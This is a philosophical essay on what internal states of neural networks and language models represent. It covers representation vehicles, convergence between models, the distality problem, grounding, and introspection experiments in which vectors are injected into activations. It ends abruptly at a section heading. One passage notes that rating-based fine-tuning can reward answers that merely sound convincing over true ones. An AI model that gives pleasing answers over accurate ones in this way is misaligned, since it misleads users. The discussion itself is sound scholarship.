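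Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit suggested that a property can explain an event without producing it. If boiling water cracks a sealed flask, some particular molecule broke the glass, but the temperature made it almost certain that one molecule or another would. Similarly, a person who wants water will probably find a way to get some, whichever nerve cells are involved. This account works well where many vehicles could have had the same effect, but it is less helpful for the twins, whose vehicles are the same.

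The most useful reply for a researcher is that content explains how a system succeeds or fails in its surroundings. The numbers in the network explain why the pump came on at three o'clock, but explaining why the tank never runs dry also requires the relation between those numbers and the tank. Nicholas Shea develops this idea in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). The objection still has some force, because a researcher who intervenes on a network changes a vehicle, and the vehicle produces whatever follows. If the pump comes on, she has learned that the vehicle affects the pump, but not yet what the vehicle represents.

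### The same network, rotated

A version of the refill network with a hidden layer of only two units shows what it takes to name a vehicle. A full tank produces the activation (1, 0) and an empty tank produces (−1, 0). The output unit's *readout*, its list of weights, is also (1, 0). The unit combines these weights with the activation as the probe did, so the score is 1 for the full tank and −1 for the empty one. The pump comes on when the score is negative.

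Now rotate both activations by 45 degrees about the origin. The full tank's activation becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the empty tank's (−0.71, −0.71). If we rotate the readout in the same way, it becomes (0.71, 0.71), and the score for the full tank is

0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 1

The empty tank again scores about −1. An engineer could build this second network by rotating both the weights that lead into the hidden layer and the readout. The two networks would give the same answer for every photograph.

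Setting unit 1 to zero in the first network makes both scores 0, so the output no longer depends on the tank. In the second network, the same change leaves scores of about 0.5 and −0.5, so the pump still comes on at the right times. "Unit 1 represents the fuel level" therefore describes the first network well and the second poorly. In both networks, however, the activations for full and empty tanks differ along a direction, and the readout measures the position along it. The direction's coordinates are (1, 0) in the first network and (0.71, 0.71) in the second.

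Rotation can change a network's output when the network applies a function to each unit separately, as many networks do. One such function replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a third photograph produces (0, 1) in the first network and therefore (−0.71, 0.71) in the second. Both networks score 0 without the function. When it is applied, the first network still scores 0, but the activation in the second becomes (0, 0.71) and its score rises to about 0.5. Individual units therefore make a difference to the computation in such networks, which is a reason to examine them individually.

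Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a set of hypotheses an *equivalence class* if no available way of interacting with a model distinguishes them. A researcher can tell our two networks apart by switching off one unit, but not by showing them photographs and watching the pump. How precisely she can identify the vehicle therefore depends on what she can do to the network.

### Units, directions and regions

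A single unit is the easiest vehicle to name, but a network may spread a concept over many units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others, which also showed that networks can learn to spread concepts this way by themselves. No single unit then carries the whole content, and one unit may help carry several contents.

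A direction suits a property that comes in degrees, such as fuel level. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have found directions in language models for the sentiment of film reviews and for the latitude and longitude of places. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent properties of their inputs as directions. Its strong form covers all such properties, but the survey lists several counterexamples. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some arrange numbers along a spiral.

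When the days of the week are represented as points on a circle, the vehicle for "Tuesday" has to be a position in a plane, because a circle does not reduce to one direction. If the seven days are equally spaced round a circle of radius 1, with Monday at the far right, their horizontal coordinates are 1.00 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday, −0.22 for Wednesday, −0.90 for Thursday, −0.90 for Friday, −0.22 for Saturday and 0.62 for Sunday. Tuesday and Sunday have the same coordinate, so a readout that uses only the horizontal direction can't distinguish them.

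Shea argued for a different kind of vehicle in *Content and its Vehicles in Connectionist Systems* (2007). In some networks that sort things into categories, training gathers the activations for each category into a cluster, and Shea proposed that the cluster is the vehicle because it explains how the network classifies new samples correctly. A new sample usually produces an activation that has never occurred before, so the explanation has to be that the activation falls within an existing cluster, rather than its exact values. But if the cluster is the vehicle, differences within it carry no content of their own, which would be wrong for a property like fuel level.

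We need not assume the same kind of vehicle for every network, or even for every part of one. Mallory argues against looking for "the" vehicle in a language model, and separates what the weights store from what activations carry as the model runs. Candidates can reasonably be judged by how the rest of the network responds to them. A direction is a good candidate if the network responds to small changes along it, and a region is a good candidate if the network responds the same way to every point inside it.

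Whether a researcher finds a vehicle can also depend on how she describes the content. Lee and colleagues discuss a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes trained to find a direction distinguishing black pieces from white ones were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When researchers instead trained the probes to distinguish "my" pieces from "your" pieces, from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy reached 99 per cent in the fourth layer. From the first result alone, someone could have concluded that the model does not use directions for the pieces, when the researchers had described the content wrongly.

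### The two meanings of "feature"

People who study networks usually talk about "features", a word that obscures the difference between content and the state that carries it. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). An influential 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues describes features as "connected by weights", which makes them parts of the network, but elsewhere uses the word for things like the eyes and whiskers of a cat. A 2022 article by Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly uses it for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but sometimes for directions in the network. Joshi and colleagues have since defined a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace of the space of activations (a line or plane through the origin, or its equivalent in more dimensions), leaving open whether it means anything.

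"The model has a dog feature" could mean that the model has a unit or direction that responds to dogs, or that it represents the property of being a dog. This ambiguity matters more in "We found 10,000 features", because the number of vehicles need not match the number of contents. Two directions might carry the same content, and one unit might respond to both cat faces and car fronts.

Williams recommends replacing "feature" with "vehicle" or "content", which solves this problem. But he defines the content as the thing outside the model that the vehicle represents, and gives the territory on a map as an example. This confuses the content with the object. When the float in the fuel gauge jams, the content is that the tank is half full, but there is no half-full tank, so the content can't be an object outside the gauge.

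### Networks that arrange things alike

If different vehicles can share a content, we may be able to find out which ones do by comparing networks. Philosophers were already arguing about this in the 1990s. Paul Churchland had proposed that the content of an activation depends on its position relative to other activations. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two networks with different numbers of units have different activation spaces, so no position in one could be the same as a position in the other.

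Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered them in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000) by comparing distances instead of positions. They trained small networks to name colours from measurements of the light that coloured chips reflect, and varied both the format of the measurements and the number of hidden units. In each network they measured the distance between the activations for every pair of chips. These distances were mostly well correlated between networks, so chips that were far apart in one tended to be far apart in another. Rotation does not change the distances, so in our two-unit networks the full and empty tanks are 2 apart both before and after it.

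Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, applied the same idea to much larger networks. They describe a network by its *kernel*, which measures how similar it makes any two inputs. If f(x) is the activation for input x, the kernel is

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the same calculation that produced the scores above. To compare two networks, they took each input, found its k nearest neighbours in each network, and calculated what share of the neighbours were the same. If k is 10 and the two lists have three neighbours in common, the input scores 0.3. The average over all inputs is the networks' *mutual nearest-neighbour score*.

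Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on a broad set of tasks had more similar representations than the models that did badly. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures the vision model represented as similar. They proposed that networks trained on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to the reality behind the shadows in Plato's cave. They add that this convergence has limits, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

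In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Even unrelated activations score above zero on many measures, including centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole kernels, and the score rises with the number of units relative to the number of inputs. Depth can also raise the reported score, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest result. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 chances of a high score.

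Their remedy was to shuffle the captions, so that each picture is paired with the wrong one, and calculate the highest score again. Repeating this many times shows what scores chance produces. If τ is the score that chance exceeds only about 5 per cent of the time, and s is the real score, then for measures with a maximum of 1 the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if this is negative. A score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17 if τ is 0.4, but only to 0.49 if τ is 0.02. The nearest-neighbour measure has little to lose, because with 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, chance gives an average of only 10/1,023, or about 0.01, for any one pair of layers.

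Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart inputs are, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis. The remaining correlation of 0.45 still supports convergence on a single overall geometry, but much more weakly.

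Others dispute where the line between local and global measures has been drawn. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that the nearest-neighbour measure is local but also ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. They therefore devised a global measure that ignores distances. It joins all the points in each network with the shortest possible set of links and counts the links that the two networks share. On this measure, too, more capable models agreed more after correction. The trend flattened at both scales as the measures required closer agreement about distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, add that Huh and colleagues claimed a very strong form of agreement but based the claim on neighbour overlap, which is one of the weaker forms.

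Some of the similarity comes from the way people build networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports that models with random weights resemble one another more than trained ones do. Training seems to drive them apart from a common starting point. This is a problem for treating similarity between two language models as a sign that both have learned about the world. The way networks are built doesn't easily explain the results with pictures and captions, since a network with random weights has no information about which caption belongs to which picture.

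### Why similar geometry is not the same content

Suppose one network sorts photographs by subject, cow or ship, and another by background, grass or water. If every cow stands on grass and every ship floats on water, the two networks may arrange the photographs identically. Every measure above would then give them a perfect score, even after correction for chance. A photograph of a cow on a beach would show that their contents differ. Agreement on a set of inputs shows only that the contents occur together in that set.

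In the Twin Earth thought experiment, the rivers of Twin Earth contain a liquid that looks just like water but has a different chemical composition. A network trained on pictures of Earth's rivers and its double trained on pictures of Twin Earth's would have the same activations for the same pixels, but perhaps different contents. More photographs would not help distinguish those contents.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue against Huh and colleagues that a similarity score, however high, does not explain why a state represents one thing and not another that usually accompanies it. They want an account of what the states do within each network, and suggest asking what role the states play in particular tasks. They also cite Gröger and colleagues as showing that larger models have more accidental correlations with the properties researchers look for.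 But Gröger and colleagues measured how similar networks were to each other, not how well they tracked any property. Landau and Keren's argument does not depend on this support, because it would apply even if the networks matched perfectly.

Model stitching tests more directly whether one network can use another's states. A researcher passes the activations of one network through a simple learned map and feeds them into the later layers of another. Huh and colleagues describe work in which a single linear map from a vision model to a language model was enough for the combined system to caption pictures and answer questions about them. But the researchers trained the map on examples of the right answers, so the map itself may have done some of the translating.

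### Can relations remove the ambiguity?

Lässig's proposal is more ambitious than a comparison of networks. A string of bits is ambiguous because we need a decoder from outside to give it a meaning. Lässig suggests that the relations between a network's parts could make such a decoder unnecessary. He is interested in conscious experience, and starts from the view that a brain state alone determines what someone experiences, so that the state for a red square could not equally be the state for a green triangle. He defines ambiguity as

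H(I | R)

which is the uncertainty that remains about the interpretation I once we know the representation R. With ten equally likely interpretations it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the representation leaves only one possible interpretation, it is zero.

Lässig trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with one output unit for each digit from 0 to 9. He shuffled the output units and tried to work out which digit each one stood for from their weights alone. For each network, he calculated the similarity between the incoming weights of every pair of output units. He averaged these similarities over five networks whose units he had identified to get a reference. Then he tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of a test network's units and chose the one whose similarities best matched the reference.

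With ordinary training, this method identified 38 per cent of the units correctly, where guessing would get 10 per cent. When he trained the networks with dropout, which randomly switches off units so that the network cannot rely on any one of them, it identified every unit. Both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well, so you couldn't detect the difference from their performance. The method worked less well with fewer output units, and with two it did no better than chance. The similarity between unit A and unit B is the same as that between B and A, so it can't distinguish them. Our rotated network has the same limitation, since swapping the full and empty tanks doesn't change the distance between them.

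Lässig anticipates the objection that the reference is itself a decoder from outside. He answers that it captures a pattern that networks reliably develop by themselves, whereas the rules for reading an image file are an arbitrary convention. The same reference worked for networks with different hidden layers. But he grants that he measured the uncertainty that remains when both the network and its context are known, including the fact that its units stand for digits. He hopes that a decoder trained on many kinds of network could do without the context. He reports that another decoder used the output weights of dropout networks to tell whether they had learned digits or pictures of clothing, and was right 99.8 per cent of the time.

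That decoder also learned from labelled examples, and it only had to choose between two known possibilities. A community could write with the same ten shapes but use them as letters. A network trained on their handwriting could have exactly the same weights as one of Lässig's. His method would identify the unit that responds to the shape "7", but it could not establish whether the unit represents a number, a letter or just a shape.

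## Saying what the state is about: near causes, distant things or the state itself

A unit that responds to the handwritten shape "7" also varies with the pixels the network received, the ink on the page and the number the writer had in mind. Any state at the end of a causal chain likewise varies with the earlier steps. For example, a dog reflects light, the light forms a pattern on a retina, and a few steps later a state R switches on in the brain. Landau and Keren point out that R correlates with the dog, the light and the retinal pattern, and that it is unclear why one rather than another should determine what R is about.

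Philosophers call causes close to the system *proximal* and those further away *distal*. The *distality problem* is the difficulty of deciding which kind a state is about. The choice affects when R is right. Suppose a cushion happens to produce the dog-like retinal pattern. R is then wrong if it is about dogs, but right if it is about retinal patterns.

### Measuring what a state tells us about its causes

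One might hope to choose by measuring which cause R tells us most about. The usual measure is *mutual information*, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses in the first of four conditions for representation. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another. Uncertainty here means *entropy*, the average surprise of finding out a variable's value:

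H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because we can usually guess the result. The mutual information of X and Y is then

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y), as in Lässig's measure of ambiguity, is the entropy that remains once we know Y. If the two variables are independent, knowing Y doesn't help and the result is zero. Unlike Dretske's notion of information, which requires certainty, this one comes in degrees.

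Suppose a dog is present half the time. A dog-like pattern P appears on the retina in 90 per cent of the cases with a dog and in 10 per cent of the cases without one. R always matches P. Since R is on half the time, its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing P removes all of that uncertainty, while knowing whether there is a dog (D) leaves 0.47 bits of it, as with the biased coin:

I(R; P) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

I(R; D) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

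So if a state were about whatever it carries most information about, R would not be about the dog. Better eyes would narrow the gap but could never reverse it. To see why, we can split the information that R carries about P and D together in two ways:

I(R; P, D) = I(R; P) + I(R; D | P)

I(R; P, D) = I(R; D) + I(R; P | D)

The last term in each line is what the second variable adds once we know the first. The dog affects R only through the retinal pattern, so once we know the pattern, learning about the dog tells us nothing more about R, and I(R; D | P) is zero. Therefore

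I(R; P) = I(R; D) + I(R; P | D)

Mutual information is never negative, so P always scores at least as high as D, a result called the data-processing inequality. In our example, P scores 1 bit and D scores 0.53. The remaining 0.47 bits come from cases like the cushion, where either the pattern or the dog occurs without the other.

The same argument applies at every step of the chain. Signals in the optic nerve share at least as much mutual information with R as the retinal pattern does, and nothing shares more than R itself, since I(R; R) is the entropy of R. Choosing contents by maximising mutual information would therefore never give a reason to look beyond the state. Always choosing the most distant cause is no better, because the chain goes back further than the dog. The dog is there because its owner decided to walk it, and R is not about that decision.

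Mutual information is also symmetric, so the dog's presence carries as much information about R as R carries about the dog's presence, 0.53 bits, but dogs don't represent brain states. Yetman agrees that this would be a problem if representation were only carrying information, and adds three conditions. The system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the thing represented, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the printing works, but he uses it only to find his way around the city, so it does not represent the ink.

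These conditions exclude correlations that play no role in behavior, but the retinal pattern does play a role. A rabbit that reliably runs from dogs also reliably runs when a dog-like pattern appears on its retina. Yetman allows the thing represented to be either part of the environment or an aspect of the system's input, so his conditions don't settle whether the rabbit's state represents the dog or the retinal pattern.

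### Ways of getting past the near causes

Dretske proposed in *Misrepresentation* (1986) that a state can be about a distant thing if several routes lead from that thing to the state. Suppose that sight, hearing and smell each provide a cue that matches the dog's presence 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, and that R switches on when at least two of the three cues do. R is right about the dog if at least two cues are right, which happens 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2 per cent of the time. The dog now scores higher than the retinal pattern:

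| What R might be about | How often R matches it | Information |
|---|---|---|
| The dog-like pattern on the retina | 91% | 0.56 bits |
| The dog | 97.2% | 0.82 bits |
| At least two of the three cues | 100% | 1 bit |

This doesn't contradict the proof, since the dog no longer affects R only through the retina. But it does affect R only through the three cues, so a condition on the cues again correlates most strongly with R. The correlations don't rule out that R is about "at least two of the following: a dog-like pattern, a dog-like sound, a dog-like smell", though this may seem artificial.

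Dretske saw this objection and answered that an animal that can learn by association may acquire new cues, such as the jingle of a collar, so there is no fixed list of cues for R to be about. The dog stays the same while the list changes. This answer has some force for an animal that keeps learning, but less for a network whose weights no longer change, because its list of cues is fixed, even if it is too long for anyone to write out.

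The philosopher Tyler Burge put more weight on *perceptual constancy* in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). A woman 1.7 metres tall takes up about 19 degrees of your visual field from five metres away and about 10 degrees from ten. She doesn't seem to have shrunk, because your visual system compensates for the distance. For Burge, capacities like this distinguish perception from mere sensitivity to stimulation. Your perceptual state stays the same despite large changes on the retina, and her height is the thing outside you that also stays the same.

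The state responds to many combinations of image size and cues to distance, and the only thing they have in common is that they usually come from something about 1.7 metres tall. One could still say that the state is about a long list of these combinations, but we couldn't explain why the visual system groups them together without mentioning height. Constancy therefore gives us a reason to prefer the distal content that counting routes does not, and that reason rests on explanation rather than strength of correlation. But constancy of size and shape can't show that the state is about a dog rather than a dog-shaped object, because a life-size model of a dog also keeps its apparent size and shape as you walk round it.

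An engineer could test the refill network for constancy. She could dim the lights, move the camera and change the colour of the wall while keeping the fuel level the same, and see whether the score changes. She could then change the fuel level while adjusting the lamp to keep the photograph's average brightness the same. If the score tracks the fuel level in both tests, "it represents brightness" is no longer a good explanation of what the network does.

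Another remedy is to consider the *consumer*, the part of the system that uses the state. R makes the rabbit run, and running helps because it gets the rabbit away from a dog, whereas a pattern on the retina can't hurt it. This explains why we should look beyond the retina for what R is about, but it may make the content too general. The rabbit needs to avoid being eaten, so R could be about predators, or danger in general, rather than dogs.

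The last remedy is to consider whole systems of states instead of single ones. On *structural* accounts, such as those of Robert Cummins and of Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, internal states get their content because the relations between them mirror relations between the things they represent, as the distances between dots on a map mirror the distances between towns. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of *place cells* in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of connections between cells preserves the pattern of distances between places. A resting rat's brain may use this map to plan a route while receiving no signals from the places along it.

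This helps to explain how a state can be about something that isn't currently affecting it. But structure alone can't solve the distality problem, because each link in a causal chain can preserve the structure of the one before. In a fuel gauge, the order of the needle's positions matches the order of the fuel levels, the heights of the float and the voltages in the wire. Correspondences are also easy to find, since, as the mathematician Max Newman noted in 1928, given enough objects we can always define some relation among them that fits the structure we want.

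For this reason, most structural accounts also require that the system *exploit* the correspondence. Williams, drawing on Nicholas Shea's work, divides this requirement into two questions. The first is whether later processing is sensitive to the relations between the internal states. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to match something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to them. The second is whether the system's success depends on how well the internal relations match the external ones. Distances between activations in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the match wouldn't explain how the frog catches prey.

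We can use a system's success to tell whether its state is about near causes or distant things only if we know what the system is supposed to succeed at. A rat has to reach the place where the food actually is, but it is less obvious what a system that only reads and writes text has to get right.

### Text or world?

When a language model processes the word "Warsaw", the causal chain runs from the city, through people who lived there or read about it, to what they wrote, and then to the tokens in the training data and the prompt. Because the model receives only text, some researchers suspect that its states are about text.

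Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. A language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

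Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that such a model can nevertheless represent the world. They begin by distinguishing five things that researchers mean by "grounding":

- *Referential* grounding connects a representation with the thing it is about.
- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects it with sensory or motor representations in the same system.
- *Relational* grounding connects a word with other words.
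- *Communicative* grounding is the process by which speakers make sure they understand one another.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects an expression with information in a database.

They argue that only the first addresses the octopus problem, because the others connect representations to other representations. If we link a network's state for "dog" to its state for a picture of a dog, we still have to explain what makes the second state about dogs.

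Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have rich connections between words, sights and movements. But it would learn from records of other people's contact with the world, just as a language model does. Adding images to the training data therefore doesn't by itself connect a system to the world, though the recordings would contain much more information about the world than text does.

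Their positive argument requires that the state carry information about something in the world, and that evolution or learning selected it because it carries that information. Text carries information about the world because the people who write it live there. This connection through text is indirect, but so is most people's connection to quarks or ancient cities. In a recent Brains Blog post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call fine-tuning their most straightforward case for the selection condition. Developers fine-tune chatbots (train them further) to be accurate as well as helpful and harmless. If some internal states persist through this training because they help the model give true answers, then the world helped determine which states persisted.

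The information condition is easier to meet than the octopus story suggests. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that models trained purely on text have no information about the things words refer to. This is false if "information" means mutual information, since one can learn a lot about where cities are by reading. Williams raises the subtler difficulty that people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. The word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is near the writer, but it doesn't follow that text is poor evidence about what coconuts are like or where they grow.

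The selection condition is harder. In a common form of fine-tuning, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings serve as the reward for training the language model. So the truth affects the model only through what the raters think is true. If most raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will reinforce "Sydney". The distality problem arises again, with the rater's approval as the near cause and the truth as the distant one. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that children learn from teachers who are sometimes wrong, and we don't conclude that the children's beliefs are about what the teachers will approve of. This reply seems fair where raters check facts, but less so where they reward whatever sounds convincing.

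More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough without fine-tuning, as when a model of a board game develops states that track the board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss the early work on the Othello model, in which probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. They warn that a probe might do this by extracting the list of moves from the activations and computing the board from it, so they also call for interventions.

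Even a successful intervention wouldn't settle whether a model's states can be about things beyond its text, because in Othello the moves determine the board position. Two different lists of moves can lead to the same position, so a state that is the same for both has a kind of constancy and tracks something more abstract than either list. But no physical board needs to exist. By contrast, no amount of text makes it true that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

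Others think the objection still stands. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define through their choice of data and fine-tuning, and does not represent the world directly. But Ruyant is asking what the whole model represents for its users, as a city map represents a city for its readers, and the answer doesn't tell us what the model's internal states are about. An old thermometer in a museum case may represent eighteenth-century instruments to visitors, while the height of its mercury still indicates the temperature of the room.

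### Maps in the activations

The best-known evidence that language models represent the world concerns space and time. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2 and Pythia models the names of places and events and trained linear probes on the resulting activations. According to Williams, the probes could recover locations and dates, and the order of events along one direction in the activations matched their order in time.

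Mutual information requires variables that vary. Warsaw's location is fixed, so a model's state for Warsaw can't have mutual information with it. But location does vary across hundreds of cities, and the model's states vary with it, so a family of states can have mutual information with location.

Williams offers a rival explanation. People may mention nearby cities together more often than distant ones, so the statistics of text could themselves be structured like a map. If the model uses its internal structure because it matches those statistics, the match with geography is a side effect. The same problem arises with colour. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found a modest but statistically significant match between how similar colours look and how similar a model's activations for their names are, but the ways people use colour words could produce that match.

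To decide between these explanations, we first need to know what counts as success for the model. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and nobody retrains the model. "Warsaw" is then wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses a model's training to identify its task. Training on text alone rewards probable words, whether or not they are true, while fine-tuning on human ratings can reward answers for being true.

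But the task doesn't settle what each internal state is about. A model that only predicts text might still keep track of real capitals as a step towards its predictions. To imitate someone with poor geography, for example, it could start with the right answer and then move away from it. In text, "Australia" may occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", so a map of real capitals would differ from a map of word statistics. Williams therefore proposes adjusting the activations to fit first one map and then the other, to see which change improves the model's performance more. Better performance would mean more probable text for a model trained only on text, and more accurate answers for a fine-tuned model.

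Researchers have done parts of this experiment. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2024) studied models that answer questions about capitals. At certain layers, adding a particular vector to the activation turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing "China" pushed it towards "Beijing". The vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but the results suggest that later processing is sensitive to relations between activations, which answers the first of Williams's two questions.

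Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to addressing the second question. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of two older models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and then moved a city's activation closer to or further from the position that matched its real coordinates. Moving it further away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving it closer helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already near their best performance.

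Williams points out that neither model had been fine-tuned on human ratings, so on his account the researchers should have measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they named the right country. The researchers also didn't try moving the activations towards a map of word statistics. The results make it hard to argue that the models don't use the spatial structure, but they don't show that the models use it because it matches the Earth rather than what people write about the Earth.

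It may be easier to say what a state is about in systems that act. Coelho Mollo and Millière's post mentions robot models trained on images, language, the state of the robot's own body and the movements it makes. Some states in such a system survive training because they help it move actual objects, and a state that matched only the statistics of text would not help it much to pick up a cup.

### States about the system's own states

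A state can also be about another state of the same system. If you notice that you are only guessing, your thought is about your guess as well as whatever you are guessing about. Some researchers claim that language models can similarly report on their own activations.

If responding to a state were enough to represent it, nearly every layer of every network would represent the one before it, because each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers. Choosing a state's content by mutual information would have the same result, since the state always shares at least as much information with the previous layer as with anything further away. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that covarying with another state is not enough to make a state about it. A model that classifies reviews as positive or negative has to read its own internal states, but nobody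 thinks it is introspecting.

Suppose we add to the refill network a unit M that copies the score. If M just passes the score on to the pump, it is best seen as another state about the tank. But suppose a second camera also estimates the fuel level, and the network uses M to compare the score with that estimate and to stop relying on the score when the two disagree. Then M helps the network check its own score, which is a reason to see M as about the score. The two readings differ when the score is high but the tank is empty. M is then wrong if it is about the tank, but right if it is about the score, which really is high.

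Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is *privileged access*, which requires the report to depend on internal states in a way that one couldn't work out from the input alone. The second is *second-order computation*, which requires the report to come from states that represent something about the system's other representations, such as that someone has tampered with them. They compare this with a computer program that uses the values in its memory and can also obtain and act on descriptions of those values.

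Several experiments fail the first condition. In one, Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's own activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, but Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well or better. They also trained the labelling probe on randomly shuffled labels, so that its labels no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label.

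They found something similar in an experiment about conflicting beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. A model has learned, say, that the capital of France is Paris, but is given a text claiming that it is Rome. It then has to predict which of three groups its internal activity falls into, where the groups are defined by the strength of one of the two beliefs. For the belief in the true answer, Llama-3-70B was right 46 per cent of the time. A probe that was given only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome" was right 50 per cent of the time. The comparison was unfair because the probe had many more training examples than the model, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. If the labels can be worked out from two words, predicting them is not evidence that the model examined its own internal activity.

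A 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic meets the first condition by design. Lindsey added a vector representing some concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. The change was not in the text, so the models could not have learned of it by reading. Singh and colleagues accept that the models detected these injections with some accuracy, but question what the models were detecting. An injected vector makes a model's state unusual, and Lindsey's trials were either injected or normal. "Someone changed my activations" and "My current state is unusual" were therefore true in exactly the same trials, so accuracy couldn't show which of them explained the reports.

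Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a third kind of trial, in which the prompt itself pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered the activations directly. A model that detects interventions should say that these trials contain none. Four open-weight models frequently reported one, even when the instructions explained the difference. The models seem to have been responding to something unusual, whatever its source. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models, because the model Lindsey studied is not available outside Anthropic, so the result may not hold for it.

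Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) question a different part of the claim. According to Singh and colleagues, they argue that models can detect that something odd has happened without being able to identify the injected concept. On the fuel gauge, this would be like a warning light that comes on when the needle behaves strangely but does not show where it points. The light could still be about the needle, since "something is wrong with the needle" is a content, but that is much less than a report of what the needle represents.

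Success on the third kind of trial would not be conclusive either. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activation vector exceeds a certain length could detect many injections, but Singh and colleagues deny that it would be monitoring the state as such. One could object that this standard is too strict, because any mechanism looks simple once we know how it works. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that we need to examine the mechanism as well as the reports. For M, one would change the score without changing the photograph and check that M changes accordingly. One would then change M without changing the score. If the network stops relying on its score but still computes it correctly from the photograph, the monitoring is separate from the fuel measurement.

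Their conditions also apply only to the strong sense of introspection. On another view, people often find out what they believe by thinking about the world. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you look at the clouds rather than examine your own mind. A language model could answer questions about its beliefs in the same way, by considering the matter the belief is about and reporting its conclusion. It might then report its beliefs reliably without having any internal state that represents another internal state, just as the pump can respond correctly to the score without a unit like M.

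## Showing that the state can be wrong: why correlation is not enough

Unit M could be wrong in some situation, whether it is about the tank or about the network's own score. Many philosophers hold that a state must be capable of being wrong to represent anything. If a state were about whatever caused it, saying what it was about would only repeat its causal history, which we could describe without the word "represents". People's beliefs are also often false, so a theory that left no room for false beliefs could not explain what beliefs are.

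The requirement is only that error be possible. A fuel gauge that never jams during the life of the car still meets it, because the gauge could have jammed and shown the wrong level. Not every state has to meet the requirement. The thought "I am thinking" has content, even though it is true whenever anyone thinks it. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, accept that some beliefs may have contents that are never false, and object only to theories on which misrepresentation is impossible.

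### Why smoke cannot be wrong about fire

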